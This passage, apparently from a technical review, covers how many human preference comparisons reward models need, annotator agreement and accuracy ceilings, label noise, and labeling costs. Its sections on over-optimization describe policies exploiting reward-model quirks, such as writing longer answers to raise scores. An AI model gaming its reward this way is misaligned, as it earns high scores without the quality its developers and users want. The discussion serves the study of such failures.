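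The abstract also gives a figure of 1,000, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate of each process with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. They extended both curves and projected that a million choices under the new algorithm would match a billion under the old one. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

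The saving grows from 10 times at 20,000 choices to 1,000 times at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for the old. If the ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million choices would be about 70 times. The tenfold result could reasonably be a starting point for budgeting a trial, but the thousandfold one is too sensitive to the fit to plan around.

In this experiment, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the human choices. Asghari and colleagues picked a much larger model than Gemma so that its preferences would be complicated, as people's are. But its preferences are fixed, and its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which the reward model being trained also assumes. Human annotators disagree with one another, get tired and misread things. A few careless labels on the pairs the algorithm selects as most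 informative could do more damage than the same mistakes on random pairs. The simulator also judged the final responses, so the policy could have improved its win rate by learning the simulator's quirks.

### Reward models trained on web pages

Fan and colleagues use no human preference labels. They cut passages of mathematical web text in two and treat the first part of each as a prompt. Its own second part is the preferred response, and the second parts of the other passages in the batch are the rejected ones. A batch of 32 passages yields 32 × 31 = 992 pairs at almost no cost. They train the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, plus a penalty that keeps its scores from growing too large.

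Training on 11 million tokens of text raised the RewardBench 2 score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by as much as 7.7 points, and by 16.1 on math. Safety scores improved too, although the text was about mathematics. The choice of pairs mattered here as well. The average gain fell to 0.8 points when the team cut passages only at the ends of sentences. The team attributes the smaller gain to the rejected continuations, which then came from unrelated passages and were too easy to spot.

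These are peak gains over a model with an untrained scoring layer, and the final scores are low. The Llama model reached 36.2% on a test where guessing gives about 25%. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 57.0%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 74.7% and 78.2% for models of similar size trained on its curated pairs.

Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen reward model to train a small policy on math problems. The policy's accuracy on the MATH test rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, about as high as with one of the Skywork reward models. But using the same reward model without any training on web text raised accuracy to 39.9%, so the web text accounts for about 2 of the 15 points gained.

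*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) extends the method to images, using altered captions as the rejected responses. A small scoring layer learned more from these pairs than from an equal number from RLAIF-V, a curated dataset. Because the result is for models that judge text and images together, it provides little evidence of how many human comparisons could be left out when training a text reward model.

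Fan and colleagues see their method as a way to reduce the cost of human feedback, not as a replacement for it. The saving would depend on how long the method's benefit lasts as human comparisons are added. Askell and colleagues found that pretraining on public votes helped large models more at 500 comparisons than at 5,000. If the same is true of web text, it would most help a team with very few labels and might save little for one that already has 100,000.

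## How human disagreement limits measurable accuracy

A reward model's accuracy may stop rising at, say, 72% because the model has learned all it can from its training comparisons, or because the test labels are too unreliable to show further improvement. To tell which, a team needs to know how often people agree on the better response in a pair, and what that rate implies about the highest score any model could get.

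### Who agreed with whom

Published agreement rates are hard to compare because each study measured a different group of people. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement between their labelers and the researchers, and within each group. Bai and colleagues compared researchers with crowdworkers on about 320 test pairs. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among the labelers who trained InstructGPT's reward model, and separately among a held-out group. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) had two annotators judge the same 119 pairs of chatbot responses and counted half a point of agreement when only one of them called a tie. A newer dataset, *TASTE* (2026), has five raters for each pair of AI-generated graphic designs.

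| Study | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers, summaries from one early model | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other, same kind of summaries | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other, training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out labelers with each other | 77.3% |
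| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Two annotators with each other | 72% |
| *TASTE* | One rater with the majority of the panel | 74.1% |

The researchers in the summarization project agreed with their labelers more often than with one another, but the standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI's held-out labelers agreed with one another more often than its main group did, although only the main group had passed a screening test. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. People can also agree because they take the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer.

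The *TASTE* figure indicates much less agreement than the similar figures above, because its formula divides the larger vote count by five and so includes the rater's own vote. Five raters choosing by coin toss would match their own majority 69% of the time. Given the possible vote splits, an average of 74.1% means that two raters picked at random would agree on only 54% to 61% of pairs.

### From agreement to a ceiling

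Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each person gets it wrong with probability ε, independently of everyone else. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) describes a general version of this model in which error rates differ between annotators. With equal error rates, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε²

and solving for the error rate gives

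ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

A perfect reward model would match a test label only when the labeler was right, so the accuracy ceiling is 1 − ε, where ε is the labeler's error rate. If labelers agree 73% of the time, ε is about 0.16 and the ceiling is near 84%. At 63% agreement, ε is about 0.245 and the ceiling is near 75.5%.

A reward model's measured accuracy can exceed the rate at which two people agree. Two people can disagree because either one made a mistake, but a perfect model is marked wrong only when the test labeler made one. Training on many people's labels also lets a model average out their individual mistakes. In the Anthropic sample, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworker labels.

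A reward model's measured accuracy can exceed the rate at which labelers agree with each other. The OpenAI reward model scored 66.5% on news summaries, where labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. By the formula, a labeler with that agreement rate is right about 79% of the time, and the model was right about 78% of the time. The model was therefore about as accurate as one labeler, but a perfect model would have scored about 79% on the same test, more than 12 points higher.

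### How noise shrinks a gain

Let a be the reward model's true accuracy, the share of pairs on which it picks the right response. It matches the test label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

Each point of true improvement adds only 1 − 2ε points to the score. If ε is 0.25, a true gain of 5 points raises the score by 2.5 points.

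| True accuracy | Measured, ε = 0.16 | Measured, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| 85% | 73.8% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 77.2% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 84.0% | 75.0% |

Uniform noise in the test labels makes the measured learning curve less steep, but it doesn't make the curve flatten out. If true accuracy rises by 2 points with each doubling of the data, measured accuracy at an ε of 0.25 rises by 1 point with each doubling. So if the measured curve flattens at 68% when the ceiling is 75%, this noise can't be the cause.

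Noise in human labels can make a reward model's accuracy appear to plateau while it is still improving. When noise halves a gain, detecting it takes roughly four times as many test pairs. A true gain of 1 percentage point would show up as 0.5, which is slightly less than the standard error on Anthropic's 7,000 test comparisons, so a team could easily mistake it for no gain.

With an ε of 0.245, the formula implies that an Anthropic reward model with a measured accuracy of 72% picks the right response 93% of the time. That seems too high for models that could strongly prefer a fluent, mistaken explanation to an honest admission of ignorance. Part of the problem is the sample of 320 pairs, which Bai and colleagues suspected was unrepresentative because the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Sampling error alone moves the 75.5% ceiling by nearly 3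 points in either direction.

The 63% figure also measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. The test labels came only from crowdworkers, so the ceiling depends on how often crowdworkers agree with each other. If the researchers had made no mistakes, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37% and the ceiling 63%. The reward models scored well above 63% on the full test set, so either its pairs were easier or the crowdworkers shared preferences that the researchers did not.

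### When some pairs are harder than others

Some pairs are clearly noisier than others. In the summarization project, the most proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs, while the least proficient agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest. Meta's Llama 2 reward models were also far more accurate on pairs with a strong preference than on close ones. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) gives an extreme example from the Reddit summaries. Twenty-two annotators split 11 to 11 on two summaries of a post about a road trip, but all 22 chose the same summary in another pair.

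*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* gives the chance of a correct label as σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in quality between the two responses and β is the annotator's ability. An annotator with a β of 1 is right 57% of the time at a gap of 0.3 and 95% of the time at a gap of 3. An annotator with a β of 0 guesses on every pair.

Variation in agreement across pairs lowers the ceiling. Suppose 95% of people prefer the same response on half the test pairs, and 60% do on the other half. Two people would agree on about 71% of all pairs, which the formula converts to a ceiling of 83%. But the best possible model would match 95% of the labels on the first half and 60% on the second, or 77.5% overall.

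In the most extreme case, people are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. An agreement rate of 73% would then mean that they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the other 54%. A perfect model would match all of the unanimous judgments and half of the random ones, for an accuracy of 73%. So if all labelers come from the same population, the ceiling lies somewhere between the agreement rate and the formula's value. For InstructGPT's labelers, that range is 73% to 84%. The reward model scored 72.4% on their judgments, so it could have been almost at the ceiling or 11 points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

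Uneven noise can also change the shape of the learning curve. In the half-clear, half-close test set, choosing the popular response on another 10% of the clear pairs adds 4.5 points to measured accuracy, while the same improvement on the close pairs adds 1 point. If a model learns the clear pairs first, its curve will flatten even while it keeps learning at the same rate.

The best way to check whether human disagreement is limiting accuracy is to have several people label part of the test set, then plot accuracy against the amount of training data separately for the unanimous pairs and the contested ones. *TASTE* recommends a similar breakdown for its own data. If accuracy on the unanimous pairs is still rising, the model is still learning. If it has levelled off well below 100%, something other than human disagreement is limiting it.

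Estimating the ceiling from the same votes used to score the model is circular, because chance splits in the votes affect both. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies emotion labels, avoids this by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to set the ceiling and the other's to test the classifier. If the classifier still beats the ceiling by more than the statistical uncertainty, the paper treats this as a warning of leaked test labels, a mismatch in procedure or a ceiling set too low, rather than as superhuman performance.

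### Mistakes and differences of taste

The error rate ε counts the less popular choice as a mistake, but on some pairs nobody is mistaken. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) uses the example of judging from a photo whether someone is an adult. Even fully reliable workers would split almost evenly on a person within a year or two of 18. The person's real age would settle that question, but there may be no such fact to settle a disagreement between two readers who want different amounts of detail in a summary.

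A simulation in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) includes one group of raters who prefer answers of 20 to 35 words and another who prefer 60 to 90 words, each with 85% consistency. If this means that raters follow their group's preference on 85% of pairs, and each pair sets a short answer against a long one, two raters from the same group would agree 74.5% of the time and two from different groups 25.5%. In an equal mixture, average agreement would be 50%, the same as if raters chose at random. A reward model that sees only the text could do no better than chance, while one that also knew the rater's group could reach 85% accuracy.

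More comparisons would not help the first model. Recording who made each choice would help if the developer is willing to give different users different answers. A developer that wants a single assistant for everyone has to decide whose preferences take priority, which can't be determined from the reward model.

It is uncertain how much ordinary disagreement comes from taste. The summarization researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Some of them may have given way to a colleague, but the increase suggests that many disagreements came from missed details or different readings of the instructions, which a more careful labeling process could fix.

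### What happens when 30% of the labels are wrong

The noise discussed so far is in the test labels. Shen and colleagues studied noise in training data by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of comparisons. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept with 30% of comparisons swapped.

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
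| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues' description of all four datasets as "extremely noise invariant" is too generous for the weakest results. These are again shares of peak accuracy, which make losses look small. If the peak was 72%, the model that kept 78.9% of it would score 56.8% and lose more than two-thirds of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing.

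Most models held up well, and the Bradley–Terry loss explains why. If a share p of people prefer response A and a random share q of the labels are flipped, the share of labels favoring A becomes q + (1 − 2q)p. With 30% flipped, a 90% preference becomes 66% and a 60% preference becomes 54%. Both are still above half, so a model with enough data would still rank A first, but the score gap it learns for the 90% pair shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66.

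With limited data, the smaller gaps are harder to detect. On close pairs, a model needs roughly 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many comparisons to estimate the preference equally well, or about six times as many when q is 0.3. By the Anthropic formula, a sixth as much data lowers accuracy by about 2.7 points, which would leave a 72% model with 96% of its accuracy, close to the best results in the table. The models may therefore tolerate noise largely because their learning curves are so shallow that losing most of the useful information lowers accuracy by only a few points.

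The damage is easier to see in the model's confidence. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, which made clear pairs hard to distinguish from close ones. Methods that filter pairs by score gap, or send the least certain pairs to people, depend on that distinction.

Expected calibration error, the standard measure of confidence, can miss this problem. It is the average difference between the probabilities a model predicts and how often those predictions come true. For a model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, it fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped, apparently because the original model was overconfident and the noise made it less so. A low error doesn't make a model useful, since a model that predicted 50% for every pair would have no calibration error and still be useless. *Beyond Binary Preferences*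 (2026) reports a more useful change, in which models trained on the strength of each preference became less confident specifically on subtle or ambiguous pairs.

Random flips are also easier to handle than real labeling errors because they don't depend on what the responses say. Errors from a habit that labelers share, such as the Anthropic crowdworkers' liking for broken web links, don't cancel out the way random flips do.

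### A second label or a new pair

A team with noisy labels can pay for another judgment on an old pair or a first judgment on a new one. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still collected only one label for most pairs so they could cover more pairs.

For training, it makes sense to label new pairs instead of labeling the same pair twice. Two labels on the same pair enter the loss as two comparisons, but the second adds no new text to learn from. Repeating a label also saves little time, because the second labeler still has to read the prompt and both responses. Sampling two new responses usually costs little compared with paying someone to read them.

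Other machine-learning research partly supports collecting one label per example. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) derives a threshold of worker quality above which labeling many examples once beats labeling fewer examples repeatedly. The paper's method estimates each worker's quality from their disagreements with the model, and experiments on image datasets supported it. The method would be less reliable for preferences, because a worker with unusual taste could be mistaken for a careless one.

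Whether it is better to buy one label per pair or several may depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at an assumed $1 each with weak ones at $0.10, on five tasks with yes-or-no labels. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best at intermediate budgets, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024. Three votes on one pair make a better, more expensive label, so repeated labeling might follow the same pattern. The dollar thresholds shouldn't carry over, though, because preference data differs from those tasks.

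There is also a theoretical case for collecting several labels per example. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) considers a linear model that describes all but a small fraction of the data correctly. In this setting, training on single labels can produce the wrong predictor however many examples there are, while training on majority votes recovers the best one as the number of votes per example grows. Reward models surely misdescribe some human choices, so this could matter in practice. But the guarantee is for the limit of very many votes, far more than a team choosing between one label and three would collect.

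A team that collects several labels per pair has to decide whether to train on all of them or only on the majority vote. A 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote can produce the same majority label, so training on the majority alone discards the evidence that one pair was closer. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) compares the two approaches mathematically and finds that which works better depends heavily on the noise and on how many cases lie near an even split.

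The MultiPref dataset would allow a direct test on preference data. It has 10,461 pairs, each judged by two experts and two crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Researchers could train two reward models on 10,000 human judgments each, one using 10,000 pairs with a single label and the other using 2,500 pairs with all four labels, then test both on the same held-out pairs.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a test set is only meant to find the better of two reward models, the best use of the budget is to label more examples once each. With 3,000 labels and an ε of 0.25, three votes on each of 1,000 pairs would cut the error rate to about 16%, and the test would show 69% of the true difference between the models, compared with 50% for single labels. But single labels on 3,000 pairs reduce sampling error so much that the measured difference is still about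 26% larger relative to that error.

However, the team can't estimate the ceiling from one label per pair. If it labeled 1,000 test pairs a second time, it could estimate an agreement rate of 73% to within about 1.4 points, and the formula's ceiling to within about 1 point. To find out how far the real ceiling is below the formula's, the team would need more than two labels on at least some pairs, because with only two it can't tell a pair that divides people evenly from one where a single labeler made a mistake.

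## Whether higher accuracy produces a better policy

Developers buy comparisons to improve the policy, but the policy and the reward model's accuracy don't always improve together. When Lin and colleagues trained on only the clearest pairs, their policies won far more often, although pairwise accuracy barely changed. A team could also raise accuracy by a point without getting a policy that people like better.

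In synthetic experiments, more comparisons produce a better policy, though each doubling of the data adds a little less than the one before. With human labels, the best-controlled gain came from comparing responses from newer models, without increasing the number of comparisons. Benchmark accuracy predicts fairly well how a reward model will do at picking the best of several responses, but it predicts reinforcement learning results poorly.

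### Best-of-N selection and over-optimization

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far either method moves the policy from the original. It is zero when the old and new policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. For best-of-N selection it is ln N − (N−1)/N, or about 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

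Optimizing further against a reward model doesn't always improve the responses. A high score can mean that a response is good or that the reward model overrates it, and searching through more responses finds more of both. Over-optimization occurs when the score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored a sponge highest among 10 responses and a tornado highest among 100. A much larger reward model, used in place of human judges, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. Among 30,000 responses, the small model scored a pothole highest, and the large model gave it 0.55, so results on a single question are erratic. Averaged over many questions, the large model's score rose smoothly and then fell as the number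 of responses grew.

### Two thousand comparisons to beat chance

Measuring this with people would have required a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" reward model. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, labeled the one with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and held out 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score of the policy's responses.

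Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A reward model that gives every pair a 50% probability has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, while one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it only to 0.684 and did not change the gold score, so improving the proxies took new comparisons, not just more training steps.

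Larger proxy reward models needed almost as much data as small ones to cross this threshold. The researchers warn that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be specific to this setup. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons probably doesn't apply today, because current base models can already judge many pairs accurately without any training on comparisons.

Above the threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed

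R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α sets how quickly the policy improves at first, and β sets how soon over-optimization takes over. The peak is α²/(4β). As the proxy's parameter count grew, α and β changed smoothly enough for the team to predict the peak at other sizes. They changed less regularly with the amount of data, and the team describes that scaling as "not as cleanly described". A developer could therefore conclude from the experiment that more comparisons help the policy, but not by how much.

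Gao and colleagues also suspected, on what they call weak evidence, that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or data. If they are right, a developer could use held-out loss alone to compare spending on a larger reward model with spending on more data.

### Growth with the square root of the logarithm

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a formula for the effect of data. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters. They built proxies on Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and trained them on 600 to 300,000 synthetic comparisons.

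To test a proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and let the proxy choose the best of N, for many values of N. They recorded the highest average gold score reached at any N. This peak closely followed

peak gain = a + b√(ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. The value of √(ln M) is 3.03 at 10,000 comparisons, 3.39 at 100,000 and 3.72 at 1,000,000. By this formula, the 900,000 comparisons between the last two figures improve the policy slightly less than the 90,000 between the first two.

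The formula comes from a simple selection problem. Suppose the true quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each response's quality is independent of the others. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. The best a policy can do is choose the best of the responses it has information about, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 ln n) above average. The policy also has a KL budget, K, which limits how far it can move from where it started. Even with perfect knowledge of every response, it can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so

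gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Leaving out the constants, the gain grows as √min(ln M, K). In words, a policy is limited either by what the comparisons reveal or by how far it may move, whichever is tighter.

A team that buys more comparisons should therefore also let the policy move further. Picking the best of 16 responses gives a K of about 1.8, which limits the gain to 1.9σ. With 10,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the limit from the data is 3.3σ. The KL limit is lower, and a larger dataset would not raise it. Real reward models fall short of both limits, so more comparisons could still improve the choice among 16 responses, but there is less room for improvement than under heavier optimization.

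The theory simplifies a great deal. It assumes that a comparison between two responses provides no information about a third, although a reward model is meant to generalize across responses. The gold scores for four sample prompts were also visibly skewed rather than bell-shaped. The experiments support the shape of the curve better than they support this explanation of it.

Even the shape of the growth is uncertain. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, there was no statistically significant difference in fit between √(ln M) and plain ln M, which would mean ordinary log-linear growth. When the proxies were trained on noisy labels, 33.6% of which contradicted the clean ones, plain ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. With clean labels, √(ln M) fitted the two larger proxies better, with p-values below 0.05.

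The choice of N may also have affected the curve. The largest N was 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, while ln M at 300,000 comparisons is 12.6. If the best-trained proxies would have kept improving at a larger N, the last points on the curve are too low and the curve bends too much.

A buyer can mostly ignore the difference between the two formulas. If both match the data at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, going to three million would add 30% of the gain from 600 to 300,000 under √(ln M), and 37% under ln M. Growth in proportion to M fitted much worse, explaining only 57% of the variance for the smallest proxy with clean labels.

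The bigger gap is that, unlike real training, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used no human labels and trained no policy. It did reweight the sampled responses toward high proxy scores, an idealized version of reinforcement learning, and found the same pattern. It leaves tests with human preferences and policy training to future work. Developers also can't see the gold score, so they have to guess when to stop optimizing and may miss its peak.

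### Comparisons that keep up with the policy

The comparisons in both synthetic experiments came from a fixed starting policy. As a real policy improves, its responses become less like those its reward model learned from. Bai and colleagues found their reward models less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly, and a policy trained to score highly produces such pairs.

They also checked how long reinforcement learning could continue before the scores became misleading. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy with one reward model and scored its responses with both. Their scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples (responses the policy wrote during training, not human comparisons). After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other one. Larger reward models were more robust.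 Both halves came from the same labelers judging the same kinds of responses, so the two reward models could share errors that this test would miss.

To correct the problem, the team trained the best policy it could and had crowdworkers compare that policy's responses. It added the new comparisons to the old ones, retrained the reward model and the policy, and repeated the process roughly every week. Over about five weeks this produced 22,000 on-policy comparisons, all on helpfulness. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the team showed workers several versions of the policy at once. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in weekly batches for a similar purpose.

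According to the Anthropic formula, adding 22,000 on-policy comparisons to the existing 96,000 on helpfulness should raise accuracy by only about 0.3 points. Yet crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the new comparisons to one trained without them. This doesn't prove that the new data helped, because the preferred policy was also trained with better settings and a reward model that could process longer conversations.

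Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the early assistant. The other had about 15,000 comparisons each from the early assistant, best-of-N selection and the policies trained with reinforcement learning. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a policy, using identical settings. Crowdworkers preferred the policy from the mixed dataset.

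These two datasets are the same size, so a learning curve would put them at the same point. The policies differed because the datasets contained different comparisons. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the on-policy third, since the best-of-N third was also new. The team adds that its crowdworkers probably got better as the project went on, so the later labels may also have been more reliable.

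Overall accuracy would have been a confusing measure of the policy's progress. The reward model trained on all the data scored 74% on held-out pairs from the early assistant, 70% on pairs from best-of-N selection and 67% on on-policy pairs. Adding the newest pairs to the test set would therefore have lowered its overall accuracy even as the policy improved, so a team should report accuracy separately for each kind of pair.

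Gao and colleagues offer a rough estimate of what repeated retraining is worth. In their formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score is d(α − β ln d). If a developer covers the same distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total becomes

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so retraining adds βd ln k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The first few rounds would therefore bring most of the benefit, and they help more when the policy moves further from its start. The team derived this result without testing it. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it doesn't specify how many comparisons a round needs.

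Still, the estimate and the controlled experiment both support spreading a budget over several rounds instead of using it all on the first policy's responses.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers usually choose between reward models by accuracy because they can't train a full policy with each one. Malik and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts performance in best-of-N selection. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions in math, programming, general knowledge and other areas. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tasks.

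Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The policy started at an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, reached 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark could all bring the policy to about the same level as direct training. The choice of tasks may partly explain this, because a policy can stop improving on math and factual questions while its responses still become more pleasant to read.

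Some of the best reward models on the benchmark also produced poor policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than use the finished reward model. A team therefore has more reason to collect some comparisons of its own, even if a public reward model scores higher than any it could train.

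*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning uses a reward model only on the training prompts and on responses from the current policy. Accuracy on a benchmark with very different prompts and responses may therefore be misleading. According to Malik and colleagues, the same paper found that the spread of the scores matters as well as their order. Suppose one reward model gives three responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both have perfect accuracy if that order is right, but the first gives the policy a much weaker signal.

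Some reward-model errors also matter more than others. Wrongly ranking two responses that the policy almost never writes should have little effect on its training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are harmless to a policy and others even help it, while pairwise accuracy counts them all equally. Its alternative measures weight errors by the harm they do. They usually predicted the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, though their correlation with performance could still be weak.

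A reward model can also reach the correct verdict through faulty reasoning. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a rationale before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy only weakly predicted the quality of the resulting policies, but a score that also counted the quality of the rationale had a correlation of 0.947 with policy performance on HelpSteer3. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, claims to correlate much more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks do. Each paper tests its own measure, so independent replications would be more convincing.

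Reward models often favor an answer for its length rather than its quality. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of several sizes and evaluated it on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user requests. Higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better ArenaHard scores. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter model, answer length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on competition math problems was around 3% higher. On programming, the choice of reward model made a difference of less than 1%. A team whose policy keeps getting wordier may therefore gain more from a larger reward model than from more comparisons, although the experiment did not vary the amount of preference data.

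The most direct evidence would come from varying only the number of human comparisons and having people judge the resulting policies. Gao and colleagues varied the number but used synthetic labels, while Bai and colleagues used human labels but kept the number fixed in their controlled experiment. A developer can run the missing test on data it already has by training one reward model on all its comparisons and another on a random half, training a policy with each, and having people choose between the two policies' responses. With 1,000 independent judgments, the standard error on the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. If the policy trained with the full-data reward model wins 55% of the time, the last doubling clearly helped, but if it wins 50%, the next doubling is unlikely to help much unless the new comparisons are of a different kind.

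## What one more point of accuracy costs

Doubling the data again may not be worth the price, even if the last doubling clearly improved the policy. Developers can estimate the cost of another point of accuracy from learning curves, which show roughly how many more comparisons it takes, and from the few sources that give a price per comparison. They have to judge for themselves what that point is worth.

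### What a comparison costs

Published prices are scarce, and most are estimates. Stiennon and colleagues, who worked on summarization, and Nakano and colleagues, who built WebGPT, both paid labelers by the hour, but neither paper gives the wage. At ten minutes each, WebGPT's 21,548 comparisons took about 3,600 hours. The summarization paper reports only "thousands of labeler hours" for its 64,832 comparisons. If that means between 2,000 and 9,000 hours, each comparison took two to eight minutes. At an assumed $20 an hour, a WebGPT comparison would cost $3.33 and a summary comparison between $0.60 and $2.80, before any fee to a labeling company.

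*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a label costs $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from a language model. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says human preference data in 2026 costs about $1 or more per judgment, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than $0.01. Lambert gives no source for these figures, though he has bought such data himself.

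His estimate for Meta is higher. In his newsletter article *Llama 2*, he put Meta's spending on preference data at about $25 million at market rates, or $17.60 for each of its 1,418,091 comparisons. That figure is shaky because the same article later gives both $20 million and "$8million+", apparently an estimate and its correction. Those totals would imply $14.10 and $5.60 per comparison.

| Source | Year | Task | Human comparison | AI label |
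|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Reddit summaries | 2 to 8 minutes (derived) | – |
| Nakano and colleagues | 2021 | Answers with web references | about 10 minutes | – |
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Reddit summaries | $0.67 (estimate) | $0.06 (estimate) |
| *Llama 2*, newsletter | 2023 | Chat, helpfulness and safety | $5.60 to $17.60 (derived from estimates) | – |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2026 | General | $1 to over $10 (estimate) | under $0.01 (estimate) |

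None of these sources gives a separate price for experts. A specialist who charges an assumed $100 an hour and spends ten minutes on each pair would cost about $17 per pair. Most of WebGPT's labelers had at least an undergraduate degree, which makes them closer to specialists than to ordinary crowdworkers. The length of the task matters as much as the wage. A labeler paid $1 for a ten-minute comparison would earn only $6 an hour, so the lowest prices in the table must be for quicker judgments.

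### The price of the next point

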